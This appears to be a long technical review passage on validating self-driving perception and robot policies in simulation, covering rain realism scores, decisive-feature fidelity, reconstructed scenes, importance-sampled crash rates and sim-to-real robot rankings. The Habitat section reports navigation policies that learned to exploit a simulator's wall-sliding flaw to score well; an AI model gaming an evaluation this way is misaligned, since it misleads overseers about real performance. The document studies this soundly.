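A sensor pointed along the lane is exposed to all the rain on its path, so Xia and colleagues calculated one equivalent intensity for each path. They first gave every point a realism score by averaging natural rain samples of nearly the same intensity and comparing the resulting table of drop sizes and speeds with the table for the artificial rain. A perfect match would score 1, and the score is lower if the artificial rain contains combinations of size and speed that are absent from the natural samples.

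The equivalent intensity is an average weighted by these scores, Σ(wᵢ × Rᵢ) / Σwᵢ, where Rᵢ and wᵢ are the intensity and realism score at point i. Suppose three points have intensities of 8, 12 and 16 mm/h and scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The plain average is 12 mm/h, but the equivalent intensity is 12.8 / 1.2, or about 10.7 mm/h, because the most realistic point had the lightest rain.

The team also calculated an uncertainty band. They started with the standard error of the weighted average, widened it for paths with low realism scores, and widened it again if a lidar's readings fell outside the range seen in natural rain. To get these readings, they placed a dummy 20 metres from the lidar, counted the laser points that returned from it and measured their average reflectivity. The natural range came from RainSense, a set of 728 recordings made in real rain, which included the same type of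 lidar and dummy.

| Path along the lane | Plain average (mm/h) | Equivalent intensity (mm/h) | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 8.40 ± 0.95 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.8 | 13.19 ± 1.75 | 0.23 |
| III | 15.2 | 13.03 ± 1.55 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.54 ± 0.31 | 0.43 |
| V | 6.4 | 5.48 ± 0.87 | 0.69 |
| VI (between IV and V, interpolated) | 8.9 | 8.28 ± 0.34 | 0.46 |

A single equipment setting therefore produced equivalent intensities from 5.5 to 13.2 mm/h, depending on where in the lane the sensor pointed. Paths II and III had the heaviest rain and the least realistic drops, and their lidar readings were near or below the bottom of the natural range. Path V had the most realistic drops, but the lidar received more points from the dummy than it would in natural rain. Xia and colleagues recommended paths IV and VI. These two also did best on ordinary measures of how evenly the rain fell,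 so the new method mainly added information about what natural rain they represent.

Even the recommended paths have realism scores below 0.5, so they are compromises. Giving the unrealistic spray less weight in an average does not reduce its effect on the lidar, because the beam still passes through it. The narrow bands can also mislead. The ±0.31 mm/h for path IV is probably too small, because local intensity along the path has a standard deviation of about 1.9 mm/h, and nine independent measurements with that spread would fix the average only to within about 0.6 mm/h. At least 12.8 of the 20 metres between the lidar and the dummy lay outside the measured area. The natural samples stop at 20 mm/h, so they cannot validate the much heavier rain that many test sites produce. The study did not test cameras or radar.

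Other teams can make such comparisons easier by publishing more than the nominal rain intensity. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025), for example, describes sensor recordings made in sprinkler rain at CARISSMA, with measurements of drop size, wind and visibility.

### Three standards of similarity for images

Developers can compare a synthetic image with a real one by how the two look, by what the perception system outputs for each, or by the evidence the system bases those outputs on.

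| Standard | Typical measurement | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The images look alike | Difference in pixels, or a score for perceived similarity | A small visual difference that changes the system's output |
| The outputs are alike | Difference in steering angle, or overlap between the areas marked as road | A system that reaches the same output using a cue found only in the simulator |
| The system relies on the same evidence | Difference between maps of the image regions that most affect the output | A mistake that the system makes in both images, or an error in the maps |

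The first standard can also be too strict, since, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, a visible difference need not affect a test verdict.

The third standard matters most when testers use the simulator for conditions in which they have no real images. Suppose a network finds the edge of the road from the kerb in real images, but in synthetic images from an unnaturally sharp line where the simulator joins the road to the grass. On a clear day, it marks the same area as road in both, so comparing the outputs would not reveal the problem. The testers then simulate snow covering the kerb, and the network still passes because the sharp line remains faintly visible. On a real snowy road, it would have neither the kerb nor the line to locate the edge.

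### Testing whether a network uses the same evidence

In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) use "mechanism parity" to mean that a system relies on the same evidence in a real image and its synthetic counterpart. They chose 96 closely matched frames from three scenes in KITTI, a set of real driving images, and Virtual KITTI 2, a synthetic copy that follows the same camera path frame by frame. They then used ten versions of an image generator to make a synthetic counterpart of each.

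The three networks under test predicted the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. All three were frozen (their weights and settings did not change), so any difference between a network's results on two paired images came from the images.

To find the decisive evidence, a program searches for a small change to the image that would shift the network's output by a set amount. This is a counterfactual test: it shows what would have had to be different for the network to give another answer. The program minimises

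(s − target)² + w × (average size of the change) + λ × (roughness of the change),

where s summarises the network's output, and w and λ set the penalties for large and patchy changes. Among the attempts that achieve at least 80% of the intended shift, it keeps the one that alters the image least. If most of that alteration falls on the lane markings, the network's answer depended mainly on them.

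The program then averages the alteration within each square of a 16 by 16 grid, which gives a map M for each image. The distance between the two maps, called Decisive-Feature Fidelity (DFF), is

DFF = (1/256) × Σ (M_real − M_synthetic)².

A DFF of zero means the maps are identical. Suppose the decisive change averages 0.02 in 16 squares along the kerb of the real image, and 0.02 in 16 squares of sky in the synthetic one. The maps then differ by 0.02 in 32 squares, so DFF = 32 × 0.0004 / 256 = 0.00005. This value is tiny even though the network relies on entirely different parts of the two images, so DFF values are meaningful only in comparison with others for the same network.

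Safaei and colleagues also trained a copy of the steering network to give the right answer for the wrong reason. Its training images had a small patch in the top-left corner whose brightness encoded the correct steering angle, and it learned to use the patch and almost ignore the road. They trained a second copy on images with an uninformative patch, so it had to keep using the road. On 60 new images, they set the patch to match the original network's prediction. Both copies then agreed with the original equally well, so comparing outputs could not distinguish them. But the first copy's decisive evidence was concentrated on the patch, at 3.5 times the level expected by chance, and its DFF from the original was 2.1 times that of the second copy. The metric can therefore detect a known change of evidence, at least for steering. A similar experiment with the other two networks did not work.

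In the main experiment, ten generators, 96 frames and three networks gave 2,880 comparisons. Output agreement was only weakly correlated with DFF, with rank correlations of +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines. If similar outputs implied similar evidence, these correlations would be strongly negative. In 426 comparisons (14.8%), the synthetic image ranked high on appearance and output agreement but also high on mismatched evidence. About 13.5% would have done so if the two rankings had been unrelated. In this sample, then, meeting the standards for appearance and output agreement gave almost no assurance of meeting the standard for evidence.

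However, the areas that the network marked as drivable in the real and synthetic images overlapped by only 45% on average, so a developer would already have rejected many of the images in this sample for their outputs. The maps also depend on the method used to draw them. When Safaei and colleagues tried a second method, its DFF rankings correlated well with those of the first for drivable area (0.87) but hardly at all for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). They recommend the metric for choosing which cases to investigate and do not treat a low DFF as proof of safety.

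The group's earlier paper *C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) combines the maps with labels for objects in the scene. Terrain, walls and sky mattered more to the steering network in the original Virtual KITTI images than in the real ones, and traffic signs, trucks and buildings mattered less. An engineer could start by checking how the simulator draws those things. Improving the images is harder. In one example from *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025), adjusting a generator to match the network's outputs cut the output error by 74% but increased DFF by 16%. Adjusting generators to reduce DFF as well brought modest gains in that study and no significant gain in the later one.

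All these comparisons need a real image of the same scene. Developers use simulation largely for dangerous encounters that nobody has photographed, and they cannot check any of the three standards directly in those cases.

### Scenes rebuilt from recorded drives

Developers can now build simulators from recordings of real streets. One common method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents a street as a cloud of coloured, partly transparent blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images. Generative models can fill in missing parts or create whole driving videos, and Waymo's world model also generates sensor data. Images made with these methods can look much more like camera footage than those from older simulators.

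A rebuilt scene also removes a limitation of open-loop tests, since the simulator can draw a new view when the software steers away from the recorded path. But the recording contains no image from the new position. Suppose the original car drove past a parked van. From a lane further left, its camera would have seen the pavement behind the van, where a child may have been standing. Reconstructions with and without a child there could both match every recorded frame, and a generative model might fill the gap with a clean, plausible image of empty pavement.

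Testers often hold back some frames from the recorded drive and check whether the reconstruction predicts them. These frames lie between others taken from almost the same position, so the check reveals little about how accurately the reconstruction renders views from another lane. Han, Jia and colleagues (2024) made a harder test in *Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark* by using images from other drives along the same streets. They measured errors with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic scale on which higher is better. Across nine methods, the average fell from 20.7 decibels for views near the recorded path to 15.6 for views from another lane, which means the squared pixel error roughly tripled. Changes in daylight between drives could explain part of the drop, although the team chose drives with similar lighting. A method designed to handle lighting differences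 scored higher overall but still fell from 28.2 to 20.2.

Newer methods are better but have not closed the gap. In *ReconDreamer#*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) alternate between training a reconstruction and training a generative model that repairs its images. On the benchmark by Han and colleagues, their method scored 21.6 decibels for views from another lane, against 15.1 for an older method. It scored 36.9 on recorded views from a different dataset. *WildCity* (2026) reports that images from every method compared got worse as the camera moved 1, 3 and 5 metres off the recorded path.

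Without a real image from the new position, researchers check the generated image indirectly. *Point as Skeleton* (2026) describes a check that compares where the simulator placed vehicles with where a separate program finds them in the generated image. This can reveal a missing or misplaced car, but it cannot show that a real camera would have recorded the same picture. In *WorldLens* (2025), the reference for a new viewpoint is a rendering of a reconstructed real scene, so it may contain reconstruction errors.

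Indirect checks can also give conflicting results. When Liu and colleagues added only the repeated training to their earlier method, images from 6 metres to the side looked more like real ones overall, but the lane markings matched their expected positions slightly less well. Adding a better model of the road surface corrected this. They warn that the repaired images may have a "coherent but incorrect appearance", which would be harder for a tester to notice than blur.

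How much such errors matter depends on the claim the test is meant to support. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that one driving model's perception score, which measures how well it maps the road, pavements and vehicles, fell from 46.0 on real views to 37.6 on rendered ones. The developers still judged the rendered images good enough to approximate closed-loop tests of planning. That may be reasonable for comparing two planners affected by the same errors, but a drop of this size would undermine a claim about how reliably the car detects other road users.

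The comparisons with real images from another lane also exclude those road users. Han and colleagues masked out anything that could move because cars and pedestrians had changed between drives. Liu and colleagues also masked out anything that could move. Their scores therefore cover buildings, road surfaces and trees. To check how a pedestrian should look from the next lane, a developer would need two vehicles to record the same person at the same moment.

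## Estimating crash rates by oversampling dangerous encounters

To estimate a car's crash rate, testers need to know how often other drivers do dangerous things near it and how often it then crashes. Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan developed a way to estimate the crash rate without driving hundreds of millions of miles. They put the car among virtual vehicles that cut in or brake hard far more often than real ones do, then correct for the exaggeration by counting each resulting crash as a small fraction of a crash. The car itself can be simulated, or it can be a real one on a test track.

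### How the weighting works

Statisticians call this method importance sampling. Suppose another vehicle cuts in dangerously close in 1 of every 100,000 real encounters but 1 of every 10 test encounters. The test makes the cut-in 10,000 times as common, so a crash that results from it counts as 1/10,000 of a crash.

In general, let x stand for everything the other vehicles do during an encounter. Let p(x) be the probability of that behaviour in natural traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. Let c(x) be 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it does not. The natural crash probability P is a sum over all possible encounters:

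P = Σ c(x) × p(x).

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the total unchanged:

P = Σ [c(x) × p(x)/q(x)] × q(x).

The right-hand side is the average value of the bracket when encounters occur with the test probabilities q(x). A tester can therefore run n encounters in the dangerous traffic and estimate P as

(1/n) × Σ c(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the weight of the encounter. Encounters without a crash add nothing to the sum, but they still count towards n.

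This estimator is unbiased, which means that if the tester repeated the whole programme many times, the estimates would average out at P. This holds only if q(x) is above zero for every encounter that can happen naturally and end in a crash. If no virtual driver ever runs a red light, for example, the estimate leaves out all red-light crashes. The tester also has to know p(x), which in practice comes from a model of traffic. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses "unbiased" to mean that the result agrees on average with ordinary testing in the same simulated traffic.

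The weights make it possible to estimate a crash rate from a deliberately difficult test. ISO 21448, a standard for road-vehicle safety, suggests choosing test routes by how critical they are, but it is hard to quantify how much driving this saves. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) proposes importance sampling as a possible way to do so.

### How many tests the method saves

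In ordinary testing, q equals p and every weight is 1. After n encounters, the standard error of the estimated crash probability is √(P(1 − P)/n). For a 95% confidence interval of ±30%, 1.96 standard errors must equal 0.3P, so

n = (1.96/0.3)² × (1 − P)/P.

If P is one in a million, n is about 43 million.

Now suppose the dangerous traffic raises the crash probability to one in 100, and every crash has a weight of 1/10,000. The formula then gives about 4,200 encounters. Either programme would produce a little over 40 crashes. The precision depends on the number of crashes, and the dangerous traffic produces them 10,000 times as often per encounter.

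Real weights are unequal, which can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose half of the one-in-a-million risk comes from cut-ins and half from drivers running red lights. The test again produces a cut-in crash in one encounter in 100, but makes red-light crashes only ten times as common as in reality, or one in 200,000. In 4,200 encounters, there is a 98% chance that no red-light crash happens. The estimate would then be about half the true value, with an interval of about ±30% that excludes the true value. In the other 2% of programmes, a single red-light crash with a weight of 1/10 would push the estimate to about 24 times the true value. A developer runs only one programme, so it cannot rely on the estimate being correct on average over many.

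### Which vehicle misbehaves, and when

Weights are more likely to be unequal in long encounters with many vehicles, because the weight of an encounter is a product of ratios, one for every decision by every vehicle. If testers altered all the decisions, the weights would vary so much that a few crashes would dominate the estimate. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) avoided this in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* by altering the decisions of at most one vehicle at a time, and only at critical moments.

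Each simulated vehicle chooses once a second among 33 manoeuvres: a lane change to either side or one of 31 levels of acceleration. For each manoeuvre of each nearby vehicle, a program multiplies the manoeuvre's probability in natural driving by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash with the car under test. The program adds up these products for each vehicle and alters the behaviour of the one with the highest total. If no vehicle poses a danger, they all drive naturally.

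The altered vehicle draws its manoeuvre from a mixture of natural and dangerous behaviour, in equal shares in one version. In that version, if a vehicle would naturally cut in with a probability of one in 10,000 at that moment and has no other dangerous manoeuvre, it cuts in slightly more than half the time in the test, and the weight for doing so is about 1/5,000. If it stays in its lane, the weight is 2. The program multiplies these weights over all the critical moments in the encounter. Because natural driving is always part of the mixture, the test can still produce any manoeuvre that the traffic model allows. In the 2021 simulations, the program altered fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the car.

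Testers usually don't know how the real software will react, so they estimate the chance of a crash using a simple stand-in for the car. In theory, a poor stand-in slows the method without biasing it, but in practice it can make some kinds of crash so rare in the tests that none appear, as with the red lights above.

Feng and colleagues encountered a related problem when they trained a neural network to set how often the chosen vehicle should make its dangerous manoeuvre. A network that learned only from traffic it had generated itself underestimated the crash rate, because once it stopped producing some kind of crash, it had no further examples from which to learn that the crash mattered. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule, under which the vehicle made the manoeuvre 1% of the time.

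### The simulated and track experiments

The natural probabilities came from two programmes that recorded everyday driving around Ann Arbor, Michigan. For the 2021 study, Feng and colleagues selected highway driving on dry roads in daylight, which gave them more than 186 million data points and about 14,000 lane changes. They tested two simulated automated drivers, one based on standard rules and the other trained by trial and error. The 2023 study added other roads and a real car. The table compares the number of tests needed for a 90% confidence interval of ±30%.

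| Experiment | Tests in dangerous traffic | Tests in ordinary traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, rule-based driver (2021) | 87,400 | 43.9 million | About 500 times |
| Simulated highway, trained driver (2021) | 23,200 | 141 million | About 6,000 times |
| Simulated two-lane highway (2023) | 91,000 | 190 million | About 2,100 times |
| Simulated German roundabout (2023) | 3,760 | 8.9 million | About 2,400 times |
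| Real car on a highway track (2023) | 156 | 25 million | About 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track (2023) | 117 | 21 million | About 180,000 times |

For the two-lane highway, the 2023 team also ran the slow method as a check. In 234 million tests of 400 metres each, the simulated car crashed 0.158 times per million tests. In the dangerous traffic, it crashed in about one test in 310, or 20,000 times as often. The number of tests needed fell by a factor of only about 2,000, because the crashes had unequal weights. After weighting, the estimates for each type of crash agreed with those from the slow method to within the experiment's precision.

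This is good evidence that the weighting works for the overall rate. The evidence is weaker for individual types of crash, since the ordinary tests would have contained only about 37 crashes in total. The comparison also cannot show that the rate is right for real roads, because both sets of tests used the same traffic model for natural behaviour.

For the track experiments, Feng and colleagues drove a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a 4-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility and on the streets of Mcity, the university's test site. A simulator moved virtual vehicles around a digital copy of each track. Roadside radio units sent their positions to the car and returned the car's position to the simulator, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The car's cameras and lidar therefore did not have to detect the traffic in this vehicle-in-the-loop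 test. All crashes were virtual, which was essential because reaching that precision in 156 tests requires at least about 25 crashes.

The track experiment has no result from ordinary driving to compare with. Running 25 million tests on the highway loop would mean driving 100 million kilometres if each test was one lap, so the 25 million figure is calculated from the estimated crash rate. The team also simplified the traffic, because they expected the full model to require around 10,000 laps even with the dangerous driving. They replaced it with randomised versions of two standard models of following and lane changing. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work with a real car, but its figures do not estimate how often that car would crash in Michigan traffic.

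### What happens if the traffic model is wrong

In the earlier example, a driver cuts in dangerously in one real encounter in 100,000. If the car crashes in a tenth of these cases, the true crash probability is one in a million per encounter. Now suppose the traffic model understates the frequency of cut-ins fivefold, at one in 500,000. The test still produces a cut-in in one of every ten encounters, so 4,200 encounters still lead to about 42 crashes. But each crash gets a weight of 1/50,000 instead of the correct 1/10,000.

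The estimate is 0.2 crashes per million encounters, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.14 to 0.26, but the true value is 1. Running ten times as many tests would narrow the interval to between 0.18 and 0.22, still centred on the wrong value. The results would not reveal the error, because it affects only the weights and not the crashes themselves. If a crash requires two unusual manoeuvres and the model understates the probability of each fivefold, the errors multiply and the estimate is 25 times too low.

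Errors in traffic models can be much larger than this. Developers fit the models mostly to ordinary driving, which contains very few extreme manoeuvres, so the assumed shape of the distribution determines how often those manoeuvres occur in the model. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict a vehicle's acceleration a fifth of a second ahead, along with the standard deviation of the prediction error. Across their datasets, the real acceleration differed from the prediction by more than five of these standard deviations about 71,000 times as often, on average, as a normal distribution implies.

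They proposed a distribution with a heavier tail, in which the probability of an error larger than s standard deviations is (1 + s/a)^(1/k). The positive parameter a sets the scale, and the negative parameter k controls how slowly the tail shrinks. On average, this formula came within about 12% of the observed frequency of the large errors.

The shape of the distribution strongly affected the simulated crash rate. With the normal distribution, simulated human drivers covered 35.3 million miles without a crash, whereas the real rate of about 2 crashes per million miles would have produced about 70. With the heavier tail, the rate was 3.1 per million miles, and Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference from the real rate. That test is weak, however, because their reported test score implies only about four simulated crashes, which is compatible with any rate from about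 0.9 to 8 per million miles. The results are strong evidence against the normal distribution, but they do not show that the heavier-tailed one gives a crash rate accurate to within the ±30% in the earlier examples.

### Checking the traffic against recorded crashes

Researchers can also compare crashes in simulated human traffic with police records. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) did this for a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, where roadside sensors had recorded how people drove. In about 15,000 simulated hours, the simulated traffic had 125 crashes per million kilometres, compared with 121 in reality.

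The match is less impressive than it looks, because Yan and colleagues adjusted the model to produce it. Their neural network alone made vehicles crash far too often, so a second component detected approaching conflicts and usually corrected the vehicles' paths. It let some conflicts go ahead, with a probability chosen to fit the recorded crash rate and types. Chen and colleagues criticise an earlier simulator for a similar correction, which changed its predicted collisions by several orders of magnitude. They did not adjust their own model to crash records, so its rough agreement with them is a more independent test, despite the small number of crashes.

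The Michigan group's latest traffic model covers a virtual copy of the whole of Mcity, with six signalised intersections and three roundabouts. *TeraSim* (2025) describes the simulator, which can run with CARLA and Autoware. It produces crashes by giving every simulated driver, at each step, a small probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). This can lead to a dangerous cut-in, a missed red light or a failure to give way.

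To set these probabilities, the researchers run the simulation, compare the frequency of each type of crash with its frequency in the records, and calculate new probabilities that would reduce the total mismatch. They keep each new probability between half and double its previous value, then run the simulation again. They limit the changes because the calculation assumes that doubling an error doubles the crashes it causes, which is roughly true only for small changes.

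*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.93 crashes per million miles for the simulated human drivers, against 3.00 in five years of Michigan records. The mix of crash types was also close to Ann Arbor's records. Again, much of this agreement comes from adjusting the model. Mcity is a closed test site with no public traffic, so the researchers had to compare it with other roads. They also had no real measurements to check the simulated speeds, traffic density and waiting times against. A harder test would be to adjust the model to one set of streets and then predict the crashes on another.

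A traffic model that reproduces the crash rate of human drivers may still give the wrong rate for an automated car. Suppose that in one model, drivers cut in dangerously every 10,000 miles and the human driver behind fails to avoid a crash 3% of the time. In another, the same cut-in happens every 100,000 miles and the driver behind fails 30% of the time. Both models produce 3 crashes per million miles. An automated car that fails in 1% of these cut-ins would have one crash per million miles in the first model and one per 10 million in the second.

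Near misses can help distinguish such models, since the first would contain many more of them. Yan and colleagues compared simulated with real traffic on the distances between vehicles in near misses at their roundabout, and on the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it. Both simulated distributions were close to the real ones. However, they caution that people may drive differently around an automated vehicle, which records of human traffic cannot show.

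### How much accuracy the conclusion needs

Liu and colleagues used their virtual Mcity to test Autoware.Universe, a newer version of the system in the 2023 experiment. They gave the software the exact positions of other road users, so the result again excludes perception errors. From about 3,500 attempted laps among dangerous traffic, they estimated a rate of 3,010 crashes per million miles, or one every 330 miles, which is about 1,000 times the human rate.

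The laps also exposed specific faults. In one small roundabout, the car tried to move away from a vehicle that was edging in, and then got stuck. The Autoware developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. At a junction, the car stopped in the middle of a left turn because its prediction software ignored traffic lights and predicted that a vehicle facing a red light would drive on. These findings do not depend on the weights, so they are useful even if the frequencies in the traffic model are wrong. The team then drove several laps of the real Mcity in a Lincoln MKZ among virtual vehicles and saw similar kinds of crash, but did not estimate a rate.

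Errors in the traffic model also probably wouldn't change the conclusion that this software crashes far more often than people do. If the model overstated dangerous behaviour fivefold, the true crash rate would still be about 200 times the human rate. But software this poor hardly needs importance sampling, since about 14,000 miles of ordinary simulation would measure its crash rate to within 30%. The method saves the most testing for cars that crash about as rarely as human drivers, and for those cars a fivefold error could reverse the conclusion about whether they crash more or less often than people do.

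## Judging robots in simulation and correcting the result with real trials

Estimates of crash rates are hard to check because real crashes are rare. Indoor robots fail far more often, and a failure usually means nothing worse than a dropped can or a bump against a box. Researchers can therefore run hundreds of paired tests and measure how well simulation predicts reality. The GoMentum driving experiment, by comparison, repeated only seven simulated cases on the track.

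Roboticists call the program that controls such a robot a policy. It is usually a neural network that turns camera images and a goal or instruction into movements.

### Robots that learned to slide along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested Habitat, a simulator used for an indoor navigation competition that year. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a room in three layouts and scanned each layout to make a virtual copy. Nine policies, all trained in simulation, steered a small wheeled robot and a simulated copy of it along five routes per layout, three times each. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of its goal.

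The team compared the nine real success rates with the nine simulated ones using the Pearson correlation coefficient, r, which is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and near 0 if there is no linear trend. The result was only 0.18. All but one of the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, although their real success rates varied widely. A second score, which also rewards short routes, gave an r of 0.60, but the simulator still ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order.

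One cause was how Habitat handled collisions. The simulated robot slid along walls it drove into, whereas the real robot stopped. The policies had learned to steer into obstacles and slide around them. Habitat also measured each slide as a straight line from start to finish, which could pass through the wall, so a route could appear shorter than the shortest possible one. One policy trained with sliding scored 0.80 in simulation, close to the best policy's 0.81. In the real room it scored 0.58, against 0.74 for the best.

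Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that produced these policies, reinforces any behaviour that scores well in the simulator, even if it depends on a flaw. A flaw that would hardly affect a hand-written program can therefore account for much of a trained policy's success. Testing in a different simulator might not have revealed the problem, because several others also allowed sliding.

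Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 simulator settings, combining sliding on or off with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. Turning off both sliding and movement error raised r to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for the route score, and reduced the wrongly ordered pairs from nine to five. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), a follow-up, also turned sliding off.

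The improvement is partly a result of fitting, since the team chose the settings using the same nine policies and room on which it reported the new correlations. With only nine policies, a 95% confidence interval for an r of 0.84 would run from about 0.4 to 0.97 even without the fitting. The best setting was also unrealistic in one respect, since real robots move imprecisely. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of movement error may have been wrong.

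### Robot arms trained on real recordings

A policy trained only on recordings of real robots cannot have learned a simulator's flaws. The main risk is instead that it fails in simulation because the images look unfamiliar. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built a set of simulated scenes called SIMPLER to reduce this risk. They placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, copied real textures onto the objects and the arm, and adjusted the arm's controller until the arm closely followed recorded movements.

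In one task, the robot had to pick up an empty drink can. The team ran 75 real trials per policy, covering 25 positions and three orientations of the can.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, after 15% of its training | 92.0% | 71.0% | −21.0 |
| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 78.7% | −12.0 |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3% | 85.7% | +0.4 |
| RT-1-X | 76.0% | 56.7% | −19.3 |
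| Octo-Base | 29.3% | 17.0% | −12.3 |
| RT-1, at the start of training | 13.3% | 2.7% | −10.6 |

The correlation is 0.98, yet the simulator put the top three policies in reverse order. Li and colleagues therefore also report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which weights each ordering mistake by its size. For each policy, they take the largest difference in real success between it and any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then average these differences over all the policies. The differences are 6.7, 5.4 and 6.7 points for the top three and zero for the rest, so the MMRV is 3.1 points, or 0.031.

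A low MMRV means that the simulator misranks only policies of similar real quality, whose real order is uncertain anyway. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy, at a 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 75 trials each, the top three policies in the table are statistically indistinguishable.

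The correlation was 0.86 for moving one object next to another and 0.92 for opening and closing drawers. On four tasks with a second type of arm, it ranged from 0.58 to 1.00, but each of those figures comes from only three policies and 24 real trials per policy.

SIMPLER also correctly predicted a new result. In simulation, Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colour of the robot's arm and RT-1-X less so. Li and colleagues then covered the real arm in gift wrap. Octo-Base's success rate at picking up the can fell from 29% to zero, and RT-1-X's fell from 76% to 52%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation found after tuning, because the simulation came first and the real trials could have contradicted it.

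### Why a correct ranking leaves the success rate unknown

Suppose three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of real trials but only 50%, 40% and 30% of simulated ones. The correlation is a perfect 1 and the MMRV is zero, although every simulated success rate is 40 percentage points too low. An error that shifts every policy's success rate by the same amount changes neither measure.

Li and colleagues varied the simulated can's mass from 10 to 80 grams and the gripper's friction over an eightfold range. These changes altered the policies' success rates by up to 15%, but r stayed between 0.96 and 0.99 and the MMRV did not change. Simulators that give different success rates can therefore rank policies equally well, so one cannot tell from a good ranking which rates are right.

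The simulated rates in the table above are about 12 points too low on average, but the error is almost zero for one policy and 21 points for another version of the same policy. Adding a constant to every simulated rate would therefore not correct them either.

The correlation also depends on which policies the researchers include. Two of the six in the table are much worse than the others, and almost any simulator would rank them last. Without them, r falls from 0.98 to 0.62. A developer deciding whether to release a new version usually has to compare it with others of similar quality, and the simulator's ranking is least reliable for those comparisons.

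Li and colleagues designed SIMPLER to help researchers compare policies, and they say it should not replace real trials. A ranking may be enough to choose which of two policies to develop further, but supporting a claim that a robot drops fewer than one object in 20 requires an accurate estimate of its drop rate.

SIMPLER's pasted backgrounds work only with a fixed camera, but many newer robots also have a camera on the wrist. In *POLARIS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues solve this by scanning the scene and rebuilding it with Gaussian splatting, which developers also use for recorded streets. Across 600 real trials and more than 93,000 simulated ones, they report an average correlation of 0.83 between simulated and real results. To get their best results, they gave each policy some extra training on simulated demonstrations to help it cope with the rendered images, then compared the retrained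 policy's simulated results with the original policy's real ones. This is reasonable for ranking policies that have all had the same extra training, but it weakens a safety argument because the robot runs different software from the version tested in simulation.

### Testing robots in generated video

A world model is a neural network, trained on video, that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after each movement. The robot's policy reacts to the predicted images, and the network then predicts the next ones. Unlike a physics simulator, a world model does not need a 3D model of every object or estimates of properties such as mass and friction.

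In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict how well robot policies would perform. They tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting grapes into a box, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. They compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, including some in altered scenes. In ordinary scenes, the adapted model ranked the eight versions accurately but predicted success rates that were too low.

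To create unfamiliar scenes, the team edited the first image to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or a new object to pick up, then staged the same changes in reality. For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, r was 0.86 across the kinds of change, with an MMRV of 0.06. The world model correctly predicted that a new object would reduce performance most. But r comes from so few conditions that it is not statistically significant (with five points, it would have to exceed 0.88).

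The team also used the world model to look for dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so without first removing a pair of scissors. The real robot did the same when the team staged the scenes with props. Finding no dangerous behaviour in the world model would be weak evidence of safety, because each generated episode lasted only 8 seconds, and in one an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

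World models released in 2026 have reached higher correlations. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports an r of 0.88, based on 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy. *RoboWorld* (Jeon et al., 2026) reports 0.989. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, each evaluated on the same 90 sessions. That last comparison was open-loop, however. The world model received each policy's sequence of actions in advance, so errors in the generated images could not affect what the policy did.

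World models can also inflate the success rates of poor policies. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes baseline models that showed a robot completing a task after its grasp had failed. Extra training reduced the average error relative to a physics simulator from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The remaining errors nearly cancelled out, leaving an average bias of 0.4 points, so a small average bias can hide much larger errors for particular policies and tasks.

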